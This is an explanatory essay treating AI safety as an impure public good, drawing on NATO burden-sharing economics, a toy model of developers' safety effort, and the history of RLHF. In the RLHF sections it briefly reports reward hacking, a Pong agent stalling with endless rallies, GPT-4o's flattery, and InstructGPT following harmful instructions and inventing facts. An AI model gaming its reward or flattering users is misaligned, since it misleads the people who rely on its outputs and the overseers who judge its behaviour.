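# AI safety as an impure public good: private benefits, capability spillovers and racing

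## Public goods, private benefits and what AI safety work produces

AI safety is the work of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems unlikely to cause harm through malfunction or misuse. Writers on AI policy often class it as a public good, like street lighting or a stable climate. Everyone benefits from it, including people who paid nothing, so private companies have too little reason to fund it. But developers also benefit privately, because customers prefer reliable products and preventing accidents helps avoid lawsuits. Some safety techniques also make AI systems more capable, which can speed up the competition that made safety a concern in the first place. Economists call an activity that produces both public and private benefits an impure public good.

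### Rivalry and excludability

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, a test that goes back to Paul Samuelson in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* uses rice as an example of a rivalrous good and a Bruckner symphony as an example of a non-rivalrous one, since any number of people can enjoy the same symphony. Richard Musgrave added the second test in 1959. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, as a landowner can by fencing a field. A streetlight is not excludable, because the person who pays for it cannot stop the neighbours from seeing by it.

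The two tests give four kinds of good, which Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, illustrate with international examples:

| | Rivalrous | Non-rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| Excludable | Private good: an oil reserve | Club good: a satellite network, an academic journal |
| Non-excludable | Common good: ocean fish stocks | Public good: a stable climate, the eradication of a disease |

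An impure public good is an activity that benefits both whoever pays for it and everyone else. Many purchases fit this definition. A bag of shade-grown coffee, for example, gives its buyer coffee, which nobody else can then drink. The plantation also shelters migratory birds, which benefits everyone who values tropical wildlife, whether or not they buy the coffee. The coffee and the bird habitat are joint products, meaning two or more outputs of one activity that nobody can buy separately through it.

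A private return does not guarantee a good result for the public. Kotchen (2006), in *Green Markets and Private Provision of Public Goods*, modelled markets for products of this sort and found that, under reasonable conditions, they can either improve or worsen environmental quality and social welfare. They could do harm, for example, if a shopper who pays extra for the coffee cancels a larger donation to a bird reserve.

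### Why people pay too little for a pure public good

Suppose ten households share a dark street and a lamp costs $300. The first lamp is worth $350 to each household, and a second is worth $100 to each. One household will buy the first lamp even if nobody else contributes, because it gains $50. Nobody will buy the second, because a single buyer would pay $300 for a $100 benefit, even though the lamp would be worth $1,000 to the street as a whole.

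The nine households that paid nothing are free riders. The one that bought a lamp is easy riding, which means it contributes to the public good, but less than would be best for the group. In a separate working paper, Kotchen says standard theory predicts this result in general, with people voluntarily providing some of a pure public good but less than the efficient amount. Real contributions regularly exceed that prediction, and one plausible reason is that contributors also get a private benefit, as in the coffee example.

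### The case for AI safety as a global public good

The argument centres on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer first trains a model on enormous amounts of data so that it learns patterns (pre-training), then refines its abilities and behaviour (post-training), and then sells access to it. Building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), part of a series that governments started after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The report defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon.

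The claim that AI safety work is a global public good is at least ten years old. AI Impacts (2016) applied the economist Scott Barrett's classification of such goods to future systems that would vastly surpass human abilities. It compared the technical problem of making such a system safe to asteroid defence, which depends on the single best effort and which one capable country might well pay for alone. It considered keeping any country from seizing the benefits for itself closer to the non-use of nuclear weapons, which requires every power to hold back. AI Impacts expected governments to make a substantial attempt at the technical problem, provided they were not racing each other.

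By March 2025, when the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the report by Blomquist and colleagues, the argument had come to cover companies as well as states. A company that takes a safety measure bears its full cost but captures only part of its benefit. Rivals and governments can wait and enjoy the protection for free. If enough of them wait, total spending on safety falls below what would be best for the group. It is hard to exclude others from the benefit because both a serious failure and the protection against it would cross borders. Safety techniques also tend to spread, in a field where researchers have long published openly.

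Blomquist and colleagues treat the lower risk of disaster as the public good in AI safety, though they note that a powerful state might pay for some of the work of reducing that risk whatever other states do. Computing power, research money and skilled staff are rivalrous and excludable, and a company can keep a particular tool behind a patent or trade secret, at least for a while.

Their most awkward caveat is the "safety-capability paradox". Many safety measures need advanced technical capability to work, and progress on them can also advance that capability. Their example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which helps overseers but may also let engineers build more sophisticated and riskier applications. They argue that monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms can be separated from capability research, while technical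 alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for supervising very capable systems are hard to separate from it.

This is a problem for the public-good argument because the second list includes much of what a developer would do anyway to improve its product.

### Safety work that pays the developer

Economists have long accepted that a company can profit from making its products safe. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied this reasoning to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Customers who care about safety avoid a dangerous product or pay less for it. Accidents damage the maker's reputation, lead to lawsuits and can lead to burdensome regulation of the whole industry. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years should therefore count much of the value of safety as its own.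 The argument depends mainly on the company knowing how safe its product is and on customers being able to find out.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, worked the idea into a formal model in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In the paper's illustration the firms are travel agencies. Their chatbot may give a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then loses reputation or pays a penalty. The agency's cost for each unit it sells is

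*c = a + b / n^β*

where *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *b* is the penalty from imperfect training, *β* reflects how easily the model learns, and *a* is the cost that would remain after perfect training. More safety data lowers the agency's costs, so it will pay more for access to a safer model. The provider thus earns something from safety even though, in the basic version, it bears none of the accident costs itself.

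The provider chooses its safety spending before it bargains over fees, and it may underinvest because the fees do not fully compensate it for the surplus it has created. The agencies, by contrast, generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because they compete with one another. Tsoy limits the model to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks, so the result supports the objection only for problems like bad advice and toxic output.

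### Three outputs and two kinds of spillover

Safety work can have three outputs, and any one project may produce them in very different proportions.

A private benefit is the part of the return that the developer or state doing the work keeps for itself. If a provider trains its chatbot to stop inventing cancellation rules and can charge travel agencies more as a result, the extra fee is a private benefit.

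A public benefit reaches everyone, whoever paid for it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards. If such a safeguard stops an attack, it saves people whether or not they have ever bought anything from an AI company.

A capability spillover occurs when safety work makes AI systems more capable or faster to build. For example, an interpretability method might show an engineer why a model fails at long calculations, and so how to improve it. The developer may well profit from this too, since a more capable model sells better. Spillovers deserve a separate entry because they can help or harm everyone else. More capable systems may cure diseases, but they may also push rivals to hurry, and hurried development can add to a public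 bad, a harm that falls on everyone and that nobody can pay to escape.

A capability spillover is different from what economists call a knowledge spillover, which is the benefit that rivals get from research they did not pay for. A capability spillover occurs when safety work makes AI systems more capable, whether or not rivals can use the result. If a laboratory discovers a training method that makes its model both safer and more capable, and keeps the method secret, it has produced a capability spillover but no knowledge spillover. Publishing a checklist for handling accidents probably helps rivals without making any AI system more capable.

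Knowledge spillovers from research benefit many people who don't help pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes AI safety research as having high upfront costs and substantial spillovers, which in other fields are the standard case for public research grants. Tests for the most capable models have the same problem. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats a well-designed benchmark, a standard test that anyone can use to compare models, as a public good in the strict sense. Researchers, regulators, corporate buyers and the public all benefit from it, but its builder receives only a fraction of that value. As models improve, the builder has to write harder questions without receiving a larger share.

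Blomquist and colleagues add that calling safety a global public good could itself discourage companies from investing in it, if they come to expect that they will have to share whatever they find and still bear the cost.

### Harm to customers and harm to third parties

How much public benefit a developer will supply for its own reasons depends a good deal on who would suffer the harm. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a brake fault that could lengthen stopping distances or cause a driver to lose control. A buyer who hears about the fault can choose another make, and Volkswagen loses the sale. The fault also endangers pedestrians and other drivers, who had no part in the purchase and can't respond by buying elsewhere. Harm to people like these, who are neither the developer nor its customers, is called third-party harm.

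The market protects even customers only in part. Airline passengers cannot inspect the software that flies the plane, and Askell and colleagues expect buyers of complex AI systems to have the same trouble. A customer who cannot tell a safe model from a risky one will not pay extra for the safe one. The pressure to protect third parties is weaker still. Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, which a government could use to suppress political speech. Safeguards against that may cost a company more than they bring in if nobody can hold it liable, so Microsoft called for regulation that would require companies to invest in them. Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit, but they regard this as a worst case and do not believe it is true. Staff at technology companies do object to harmful uses of their work.

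Courts can make a developer pay for harm to third parties, and the threat of paying gives it a private reason to prevent that harm. But the victim has to trace the harm to something the developer did, and a developer may be judgment-proof, meaning it couldn't pay the full damages from its worst accident, so any harm beyond what it can pay for adds nothing to its costs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the nearest thing to an official position on this subject, lists market failures as one of four groups of obstacles to managing AI risk. Bengio and colleagues write that market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between companies' incentives and the level of risk reduction that would be best for society. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many potential harms fall on third parties. Their example is a system that lets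 users create sexual images of people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that isn't reflected in the cost of developing the product.

In their account, competition makes the problem worse. A developer that delays a release for further testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, and governments may face a similar choice if they believe other countries are not taking comparable precautions. Liability law might correct some of this, but Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing rules can, because responsibility for a harm may be spread across the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, and the user. In a later section on society's resilience, they add that developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks from general-purpose AI, though they do not estimate how much.

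## Military alliances and the joint-products model

The theory of joint products grew out of an argument about military spending. By the mid-1960s, many people complained that the United States was paying too much of the cost of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the alliance that commits North American and European countries to defend one another. Some attributed this to American virtue or to the irresponsibility of other members. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) asked instead whether each country was simply following its own interests.

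### Defence as a pure public good

Olson and Zeckhauser began by assuming that military forces protect every ally equally, whoever pays for them. Each government then buys defence until one more unit costs as much as it is worth to that country. Their example has two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. If Big Atlantis would buy 100 units of defence on its own and Little Atlantis would buy 40, an alliance gives Little Atlantis 100 units for free. That is more than it was willing to pay for, so it buys none.

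In practice the small country would probably contribute something, because free protection leaves it with more money and it may spend some of that on defence. But it will tend to pay less than its share of the benefit, and the two countries together will buy too little, like the households on the dark street. Olson and Zeckhauser allowed an exception to this unequal sharing in an all-out war, when a country may want all the defence it can get and keep spending regardless of what its allies do. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while the United States mobilised.

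If this account is right, the larger members of an alliance should spend a larger share of their income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser checked this with 1964 figures for 14 NATO members, including these seven:

| Country | Gross national product, $ billion | Defence budget, % of gross national product |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 569.0 | 9.0 |
| Germany | 88.9 | 5.5 |
| United Kingdom | 79.5 | 7.0 |
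| Belgium | 13.4 | 3.7 |
| Denmark | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Portugal | 2.9 | 7.7 |
| Luxembourg | 0.5 | 1.7 |

They ranked the countries by the size of their economies and by the share spent on defence. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Using 1960 figures, it was 0.635. Both results are statistically significant, though a correlation of 0.49 among 14 countries allows for many exceptions.

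It also leaves the cause open, because large countries might spend more on defence whether or not they have allies to protect. Oneal and Whatley (1996) pointed out in *The effect of alliance membership on national defense burdens, 1953–88* that researchers had rarely checked whether the same pattern holds among countries outside alliances.

### What an army does for its owner

Portugal had one of the smallest economies in NATO and the second-highest defence burden. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which had nothing to do with the alliance, though the extra troops may have added to NATO's total strength. Olson and Zeckhauser recognised that such national benefits give members a reason to keep larger forces, which brings the total closer to what would be best for the group. They drew the paradoxical conclusion that allies who distrust one another may have a stronger alliance,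 because each keeps a bigger army for its own purposes.

NATO's shared supply depots and pipelines provided some further evidence. Members paid negotiated percentages of the cost, so a country with a 10% share paid 10 cents of each extra dollar instead of the whole dollar. Here the small countries paid more in proportion to their income, and the correlation between that proportion and national income was −0.538. The United States had about 63% of the members' combined income but paid 37% of the bill. Cost sharing may explain this, but the facilities were also all in continental Europe and eventually became the property of their host countries, so the small members were partly paying for something they would keep.

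Olson and Zeckhauser treated these private benefits as a qualification to the theory, and the economist Todd Sandler and several colleagues later rebuilt the theory around them. *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) describes defence spending as producing several outputs, which allies can share to different degrees. A nuclear arsenal that deters an attack on 15 allies can deter an attack on a sixteenth at no extra cost. Conventional troops also protect allies, but the same army is spread more thinly along a longer border, and its government can move it elsewhere. Some operations, such as Britain's expulsion of Argentine troops from the Falkland Islands in 1982, benefit only the country that pays for them.

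A country gets the private benefits of defence only from its own spending. The larger their share of total benefits, the less the country can rely on its allies, and the weaker the link between the size of an economy and its defence burden should be.

A change in NATO's strategy made it possible to test this. Until 1966 the alliance relied on the threat of a devastating nuclear response, mostly from the American arsenal. In 1967 it adopted "flexible response", which meant answering an attack with comparable force and escalating only if necessary. European members now needed conventional armies of their own, since a weak army might invite an attack.

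The link between size and burden did fade at about that time. Sandler and Murdoch list six earlier studies, which generally found a significant correlation up to 1966 and, apart from a year or two, none afterwards. In their own figures the correlation fell from 0.31 in 1988 to 0.05 in 1996, then rose to 0.12 in 1999. None of these values is statistically significant.

Sandler and Murdoch also compared each country's share of NATO's costs with its share of the benefits. They roughly measured a country's benefit share by averaging its shares of NATO's population, economic output and exposed borders. By this measure, the Netherlands received 1.54% of the benefit in 1990 and paid 1.47% of the cost, while France received 6.39% and paid 8.45%. They found no significant difference between the two distributions in any year of the 1990s. Sandler had earlier found a poor match for 1960 and a much better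 one for 1975.

The evidence fits the joint-products account but is not conclusive. A test on 15 countries can easily miss a real difference, and Sandler and Murdoch weighted the three benefits equally only because they did not know the right weights. The correlations were low in the 1990s partly because the larger members cut their budgets faster after the Cold War. A study they list, by Bruce Russett, found that the correlation dropped markedly from 1961, six years before the change of strategy. Sandler and Murdoch expected the old pattern to return as NATO took on more peacekeeping, which benefits everyone, but their figures stop in 1999.

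### One purchase, two benefits

Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, turned the idea into a general model. Suppose a country buys military force at a price *p* per unit. Each unit yields β units of a private benefit, such as order on its own territory, and γ units of a public benefit, such as deterrence. Let *v* be the value to the country of one more unit of the private benefit, and *w* the value to it of one more unit of the public benefit. Another unit of force is then worth β*v* + γ*w*, and the country keeps buying until this has fallen to the price:

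*p = βv + γw*

Suppose a battalion costs $100 million. It adds 2 units of order, worth $30 million each, and 1 unit of deterrence, worth $40 million to the country that pays. The benefits come to exactly $100 million, so this is the last battalion the country will buy. Without the private benefit it would have stopped earlier, since $40 million of deterrence does not justify the price. But if the country has four allies who value deterrence as highly as it does, the battalion is worth $260 million to the alliance, which would gain from buying more.

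Setting β to zero gives the pure public good that Olson and Zeckhauser began with. In that case, if changes in wealth don't affect the demand for defence, a country cuts its contribution by one unit for every equivalent unit its allies add.

A private benefit can reverse this reaction. When allies spend more, the country already has more deterrence, so *w* usually falls. But *v* may rise at the same time if the two benefits are complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other more valuable. The country will buy more force if

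*β × (rise in v) > γ × (fall in w)*

Take β = 2 and γ = 1 again, and suppose that new spending by the allies raises *v* by $3 million and lowers *w* by $4 million. Another battalion is now worth $2 million more to the country than before, so it has a reason to expand its army. With β = 0 the battalion would be worth $4 million less, and the country would cut back. (Free protection also makes a country richer, which can raise its contribution for a different reason.)

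Cornes and Sandler thought that flexible response had made the allies' weapons complementary in this way. Under the new strategy, a war would begin with conventional fighting and might escalate to nuclear weapons, so each kind of force depended on the other. They report that Murdoch and Sandler's study of nine NATO members strongly supported the prediction that countries would respond more positively to their allies' spending after the change. That study dated the change to 1973, but Sandler and Murdoch later dated it to 1967, so the two sets of tests do not concern quite the same event.

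AI developers might respond to one another in the same way. For example, if several of them publish careful safety tests, customers may start to expect such tests from everyone, and a developer that has none could lose more business than before.

The private benefit also matters when money moves from one contributor to another. If two countries both pay for a pure public good and one gives the other $1 million, the giver will cut its contribution by $1 million, the recipient will add the same amount, and the total will not change. Cornes and Sandler credit this result to Warr and note that it fails when contributions also bring a private benefit. *The purity of impure public goods* (Brumme, Buchholz and Rübbelke, 2023) rewrites the impure model as a pure one, which helps explain why the result fails.

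### Five developers

The same symbols can describe safety work on AI. Suppose that each of *n* developers chooses an amount of safety effort, *q*. It earns β for every unit of its own effort, through customers' trust and fewer lawsuits. It also gains γ for every unit that any developer supplies, because it benefits when AI in general is safer. Effort costs *q*²/2, so each unit costs more than the one before. If *Q* is the total effort of all the developers, each one's net gain is

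*βq + γQ − q²/2*

Another unit of effort brings the developer β + γ and costs it about *q*, so it stops at

*q = β + γ*

The same unit brings the whole group β + *n*γ, since all *n* developers receive the public benefit. The group would do best if each developer supplied

*q = β + nγ*

Suppose there are five developers and γ = 1. If safety work has no private benefit (β = 0), each developer supplies 1 unit, although 5 would be best. If β = 5, each supplies 6 units, although 10 would be best.

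Cornes and Sandler measure easy riding by dividing the actual contribution by the best one. The private benefit raises this index from 0.2 to 0.6, but each developer still falls short by 4 units because the shortfall is (*n* − 1)γ, which does not depend on β. The shortfall comes from each developer's benefit to the other four, for which it receives nothing in either case. The resulting loss also stays at 8 per developer. Cornes and Sandler warned against reading their index as a measure of welfare, and its rise here does not mean that the private benefit has solved more than half of the problem.

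The example has so far ignored third parties. Suppose there are also 15 outsiders who do no safety work but each value a unit of total effort at γ. Another unit of effort is then worth 5 + 20 × 1 = 25 to everyone combined, so the best amount is 25 units per developer. Each developer still supplies 6, because their own incentives have not changed.

The next case again excludes outsiders, but safety work now has a capability spillover that speeds up a harmful race. Each unit of effort does harm σ to each developer, whoever supplies it. If σ = 2, a developer gains 5 + 1 − 2 = 4 from another unit and therefore supplies 4. For the five developers together, the same unit brings 5 + 5 × 1 − 5 × 2 = 0, so the best amount is zero.

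At 4 units each, every developer makes a net loss of 8. A developer that stopped on its own would lose 16, because it would give up its private benefit and still suffer the harm from the other four. If all five stopped together, they would break even.

In this example, developers do too little safety work when γ is greater than σ and too much when σ is greater than γ. The private benefit β affects how much they do, but not whether it is too much or too little. A developer's large safety budget is therefore, by itself, little evidence of whether a larger one would be better for the world. The numbers are invented, and β, γ and σ would be hard to measure for any real project.

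### Larger groups

Economists usually expect free riding to get worse as a group grows, an idea that owes much to Mancur Olson's 1965 work on collective action. This happens in the example above. If the number of developers doubles from five to ten, with β = 5 and no spillover, each still supplies 6 units, but the best amount rises from 10 to 15, so the easy-riding index falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

Cornes and Sandler found that this need not happen, because the group may at some point have as much of the public benefit as it can use. Suppose safety effort beyond a total of 60 units does nothing more for the public. Five developers supply 30 units between them and would do better with 50. Ten developers supply 60. Any further effort would bring only the private benefit, so 6 units each is also the best amount and there is no shortfall.

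The shortfall disappears only because each developer has a private reason to make an effort. With β = 0, ten developers would supply just 10 units in total, although 60 would still be best. AI safety may also have no such ceiling as long as each generation of models brings new risks.

Complements can also help. If each member contributes more when others do, a new member's contribution encourages the rest. Cornes and Sandler show a case in which each member's contribution rises as the group grows from two to four, and the index of easy riding also improves, though they do not claim that this is typical. They conclude that when an activity has a private benefit, a larger group can make the problem worse or better.

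Even identical members may not contribute equally. If one expects little from the other, it contributes a lot, which lets the other contribute little. Cornes and Sandler show that this can be a stable outcome. When it occurs between two developers, we can infer little from their difference in effort about how much each cares about safety.

### Cheaper ways to get the private benefit

So far we have assumed that the private benefit comes only from the activity that also benefits the public. Cornes and Sandler kept this assumption when they returned to the model in 1994. It can limit free riding, because a country that shrinks its army when an ally enlarges its own also loses some order at home, so it may cut by less than the ally added.

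Kotchen (2003), in *Impure Public Goods and the Comparative Statics of Environmentally Friendly Consumption*, dropped the assumption that the private benefit is available only through the impure public good, because people can often buy that benefit separately. One of his examples is a household that can choose between renewable and conventional electricity. If green electricity costs 12 cents a unit and conventional electricity costs 10, the household pays 2 cents extra for cleaner air. If the conventional price falls to 7 cents, cleaner air costs 5 cents extra, although the price of green electricity has not changed.

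Kotchen found that a cheaper conventional product reduces demand for environmental quality if the private and public benefits are substitutes, meaning that more of one makes the other less valuable. If they are complements, demand could rise or fall, because cheaper electricity also makes the household care more about clean air. Under his assumptions, the original model's protection against full crowding out also disappears. When someone else supplies more of the public benefit, the household cuts its own contribution by the same amount, since it can replace the lost green electricity with conventional electricity.

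The private benefit of an impure public good can often be obtained separately from the public good. *Impure Public Goods and Technological Interdependencies* (Löschel and Rübbelke, 2005) simulates how such alternatives affect climate policy in Germany, and criticizes analyses of impure public goods for often leaving them out.

An AI developer can earn its customers' trust through safety work, but it may also be able to get it through publicity. Suppose again that there are five developers, with β = 5, γ = 1 and no spillover, and that each wants 30 units of trust, worth 1 apiece. Each unit of safety effort earns 5 units of trust, so a developer needs 6 units of effort to earn all 30.

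Now suppose that publicity can produce trust for 0.4 a unit. Another unit of safety effort then saves the developer only 5 × 0.4 = 2 in publicity. Its own share of the public benefit is still 1, so it finds only 3 units of effort worthwhile. It gets the other 15 units of trust from publicity, so its customers trust it as much as before even though it does half the safety work.

A developer that made this switch alone would gain 4.5. When all five switch, total safety effort falls from 30 to 15, and each ends up 7.5 worse off than before publicity became cheap. Any outsiders also lose, without getting any savings in return.

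Better safety techniques can also reduce the amount of safety work done. Chan and Kotchen (2012), in *A Generalized Impure Public Good and Linear Characteristics Model of Green Consumption*, found that improving a green product can lower demand for it. If organic food becomes more nutritious, for example, a shopper can get the same nutrition from less of it. In their example, the shopper uses the money saved to give more to an environmental cause, so the environment still gains.

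A developer may have no such second use for its savings. Suppose publicity is not an option and a new technique doubles β to 10. The developer can now earn its 30 units of trust with 3 units of effort instead of 6. It stops at 3 because a fourth unit would bring it only its own share of the public benefit, which is less than the cost.

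## Training from human feedback: safety research that became a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. Researchers who worried about the safety of advanced AI made it practical in 2017. By the end of 2022 it had helped OpenAI turn a language model into ChatGPT, and safety researchers soon disagreed about whether they should have worked on it.

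### Learning a goal from comparisons

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a reward, a number that measures how well it has done. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. But nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg, an example given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A designer can write a rough formula, but the robot may then earn a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. The paper linked this problem to wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives conflict with human values.

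Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, had the system learn its reward from people instead. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the system was trained to behave in ways this model predicted people would prefer. People kept judging new clips as the behaviour changed.

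After 700 comparisons the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Its results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. People had to judge less than 1% of what the systems did. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues put the cost at about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the American minimum wage.

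People had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When the feedback covered only early behaviour, one system learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, so it played extremely long rallies.

Christiano (2023) later explained why he had worked on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate its actions and train it to do what they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, since people may be unable to judge actions with complicated consequences, and he wanted to study remedies. But before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought training on human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in its deeper problems.

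### From robots to GPT-3

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 learned to predict the next word in text from the internet, which did not make it good at following instructions. When someone asked it in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more requests for stories. The example comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who set out to fix this with about 40 contractors and three steps of training:

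1. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The language model wrote its own responses to about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call this policy training, because a system's policy is its way of choosing what to do.

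The reward model turns each response into a number. If response A scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and response B scores *r*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted probability that a person will prefer A is

*P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>))*

A lead of one point means a 73% chance that the person prefers A, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

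A reward model approximates human judgment, so a language model may learn to give bad responses that score well. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the model drifted from the version produced by the first step. The penalty doesn't help when people themselves rate bad responses highly, as with the flattery for which OpenAI's later model GPT-4o became known.

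OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the largest one, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. The figure was 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good responses. Contractors even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

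The last step of training used less than 2% of the computing needed to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers cared about, spending more on alignment was a better investment than building larger models.

Contractors judged how well a response served the person who asked, and by that measure much of GPT-3's ability had gone unused. The small InstructGPT model didn't know more than the large GPT-3. On a test of truthfulness, it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size, although the larger InstructGPT models improved.

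### The alignment tax

Policy training also made the model worse at some tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. This is an example of an alignment tax, the lost performance or extra expense of aligning a model. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a high tax would encourage people to use more capable but unaligned models.

Their remedy was to mix some of GPT-3's original training into the third step, so that the model practised predicting ordinary text while it learned to please the contractors. In words, it now maximised

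*reward − k × drift + m × success at predicting ordinary text*

where *k* and *m* set the importance of the last two terms. Simply raising *k*, to hold the model closer to its starting point, lowered the reward and never fully restored the lost reading skills. Adding the third term reduced the losses on every test and cost nothing in contractors' preferences. On a test of commonsense reasoning, the model even overtook GPT-3. It remained behind on translation and two reading tests, so the tax was lower but had not disappeared.

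A low alignment tax means a developer gives up less to supply safety. RLHF left OpenAI better off overall, because the improvement in the product was worth far more to the company than the remaining losses.

### Who received the benefits

Training from human feedback had a clear private benefit for OpenAI. The company trained InstructGPT mostly on prompts from its own customers, and contractors rated it more suitable than GPT-3 as a customer assistant. On tasks that called for using only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot trained in a similar way. Analysts at UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later.

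The public benefit was smaller at first. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but not otherwise, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic. It was also no less biased. During training, OpenAI prioritized helping the user even when a request was potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that the models' greatest limitation might be that they followed harmful instructions in most cases. Customers therefore got a more reliable product, but third parties had little protection from its misuse.

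Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that the same method can train a model to refuse such requests. RLHF thus gave developers a tool that could protect third parties, but they still had to choose to use it that way.

The capability spillover came partly from the training itself. It helped InstructGPT answer questions about code and follow instructions in languages other than English, although both were rare in its training data. Most later debate has focused on an indirect spillover, the money and competition that followed ChatGPT.

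### Would RLHF have come anyway?

Christiano defended the research in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. He argued that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' revenue at the time, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that somebody would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. He also argued that holding it back would have led people to underestimate what AI systems could do, and that progress might have been more abrupt when they found out.

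But he thought researchers could not make much progress on harder alignment problems before implementing the basic solution. Several of the more ambitious proposals use the same ingredients, especially a reward that the system learns from an expensive human judge. He guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 on RLHF and early language models had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by a few days.

One critic who replied to him thought that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic also thought that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. No other capabilities-focused laboratory had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked.

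Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first appeared. Christiano accepted that $10 billion might be reasonable once he understood that the critic was comparing it with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion. Both knew they were guessing about ChatGPT's effects. Christiano estimated that its release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

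The critic's argument depends on RLHF itself having made the difference. Christiano gave more credit to the free chat page, improvements in the underlying model, and a public that had not noticed how good GPT-3 already was. Two similar OpenAI models allow a rough comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate responses that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and policy training. Christiano considered text-davinci-003 only modestly better, although another participant in the discussion found ChatGPT much better at dialogue than text-davinci-002. The comparison is inconclusive because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. Text-davinci-002 also depended on human ratings, so it doesn't show what a company could have achieved without human feedback.

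The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically in early 2023 that the critic called it economically unviable. Outsiders suspected that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, its behavior might be evidence that imitation training was a poor substitute for RLHF, but another participant thought Microsoft had done the imitation training badly.

Christiano's argument depends on other people having been close to developing RLHF. The 2017 paper partly supports him, since it lists a long line of earlier research on learning from human ratings and says that its algorithm follows the same basic approach as work from 2012. Its main advance was making that approach work with much larger systems. Companies probably would not have ignored for long a method that made people prefer a small model's outputs to those of a model 100 times its size. The same result suggests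 that RLHF mattered considerably to revenue. A more valuable method could speed up the race more, but companies would also have developed it sooner for profit.

An early arrival also affects both sides of the account. Suppose that safety researchers brought RLHF forward by *T* months, and that each month did *b* units of good by helping later safety research and *h* units of harm by speeding up the race. The net effect is

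*T × (b − h)*

If *T* is small, both the harm and the benefit are small. Another critic made roughly this objection, arguing that if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work had been neutral at best. Christiano replied that most research matters by making things happen sooner. That is a fair answer, but the defence then depends on *b* being larger than *h*, and the inevitability of RLHF doesn't show that it is.

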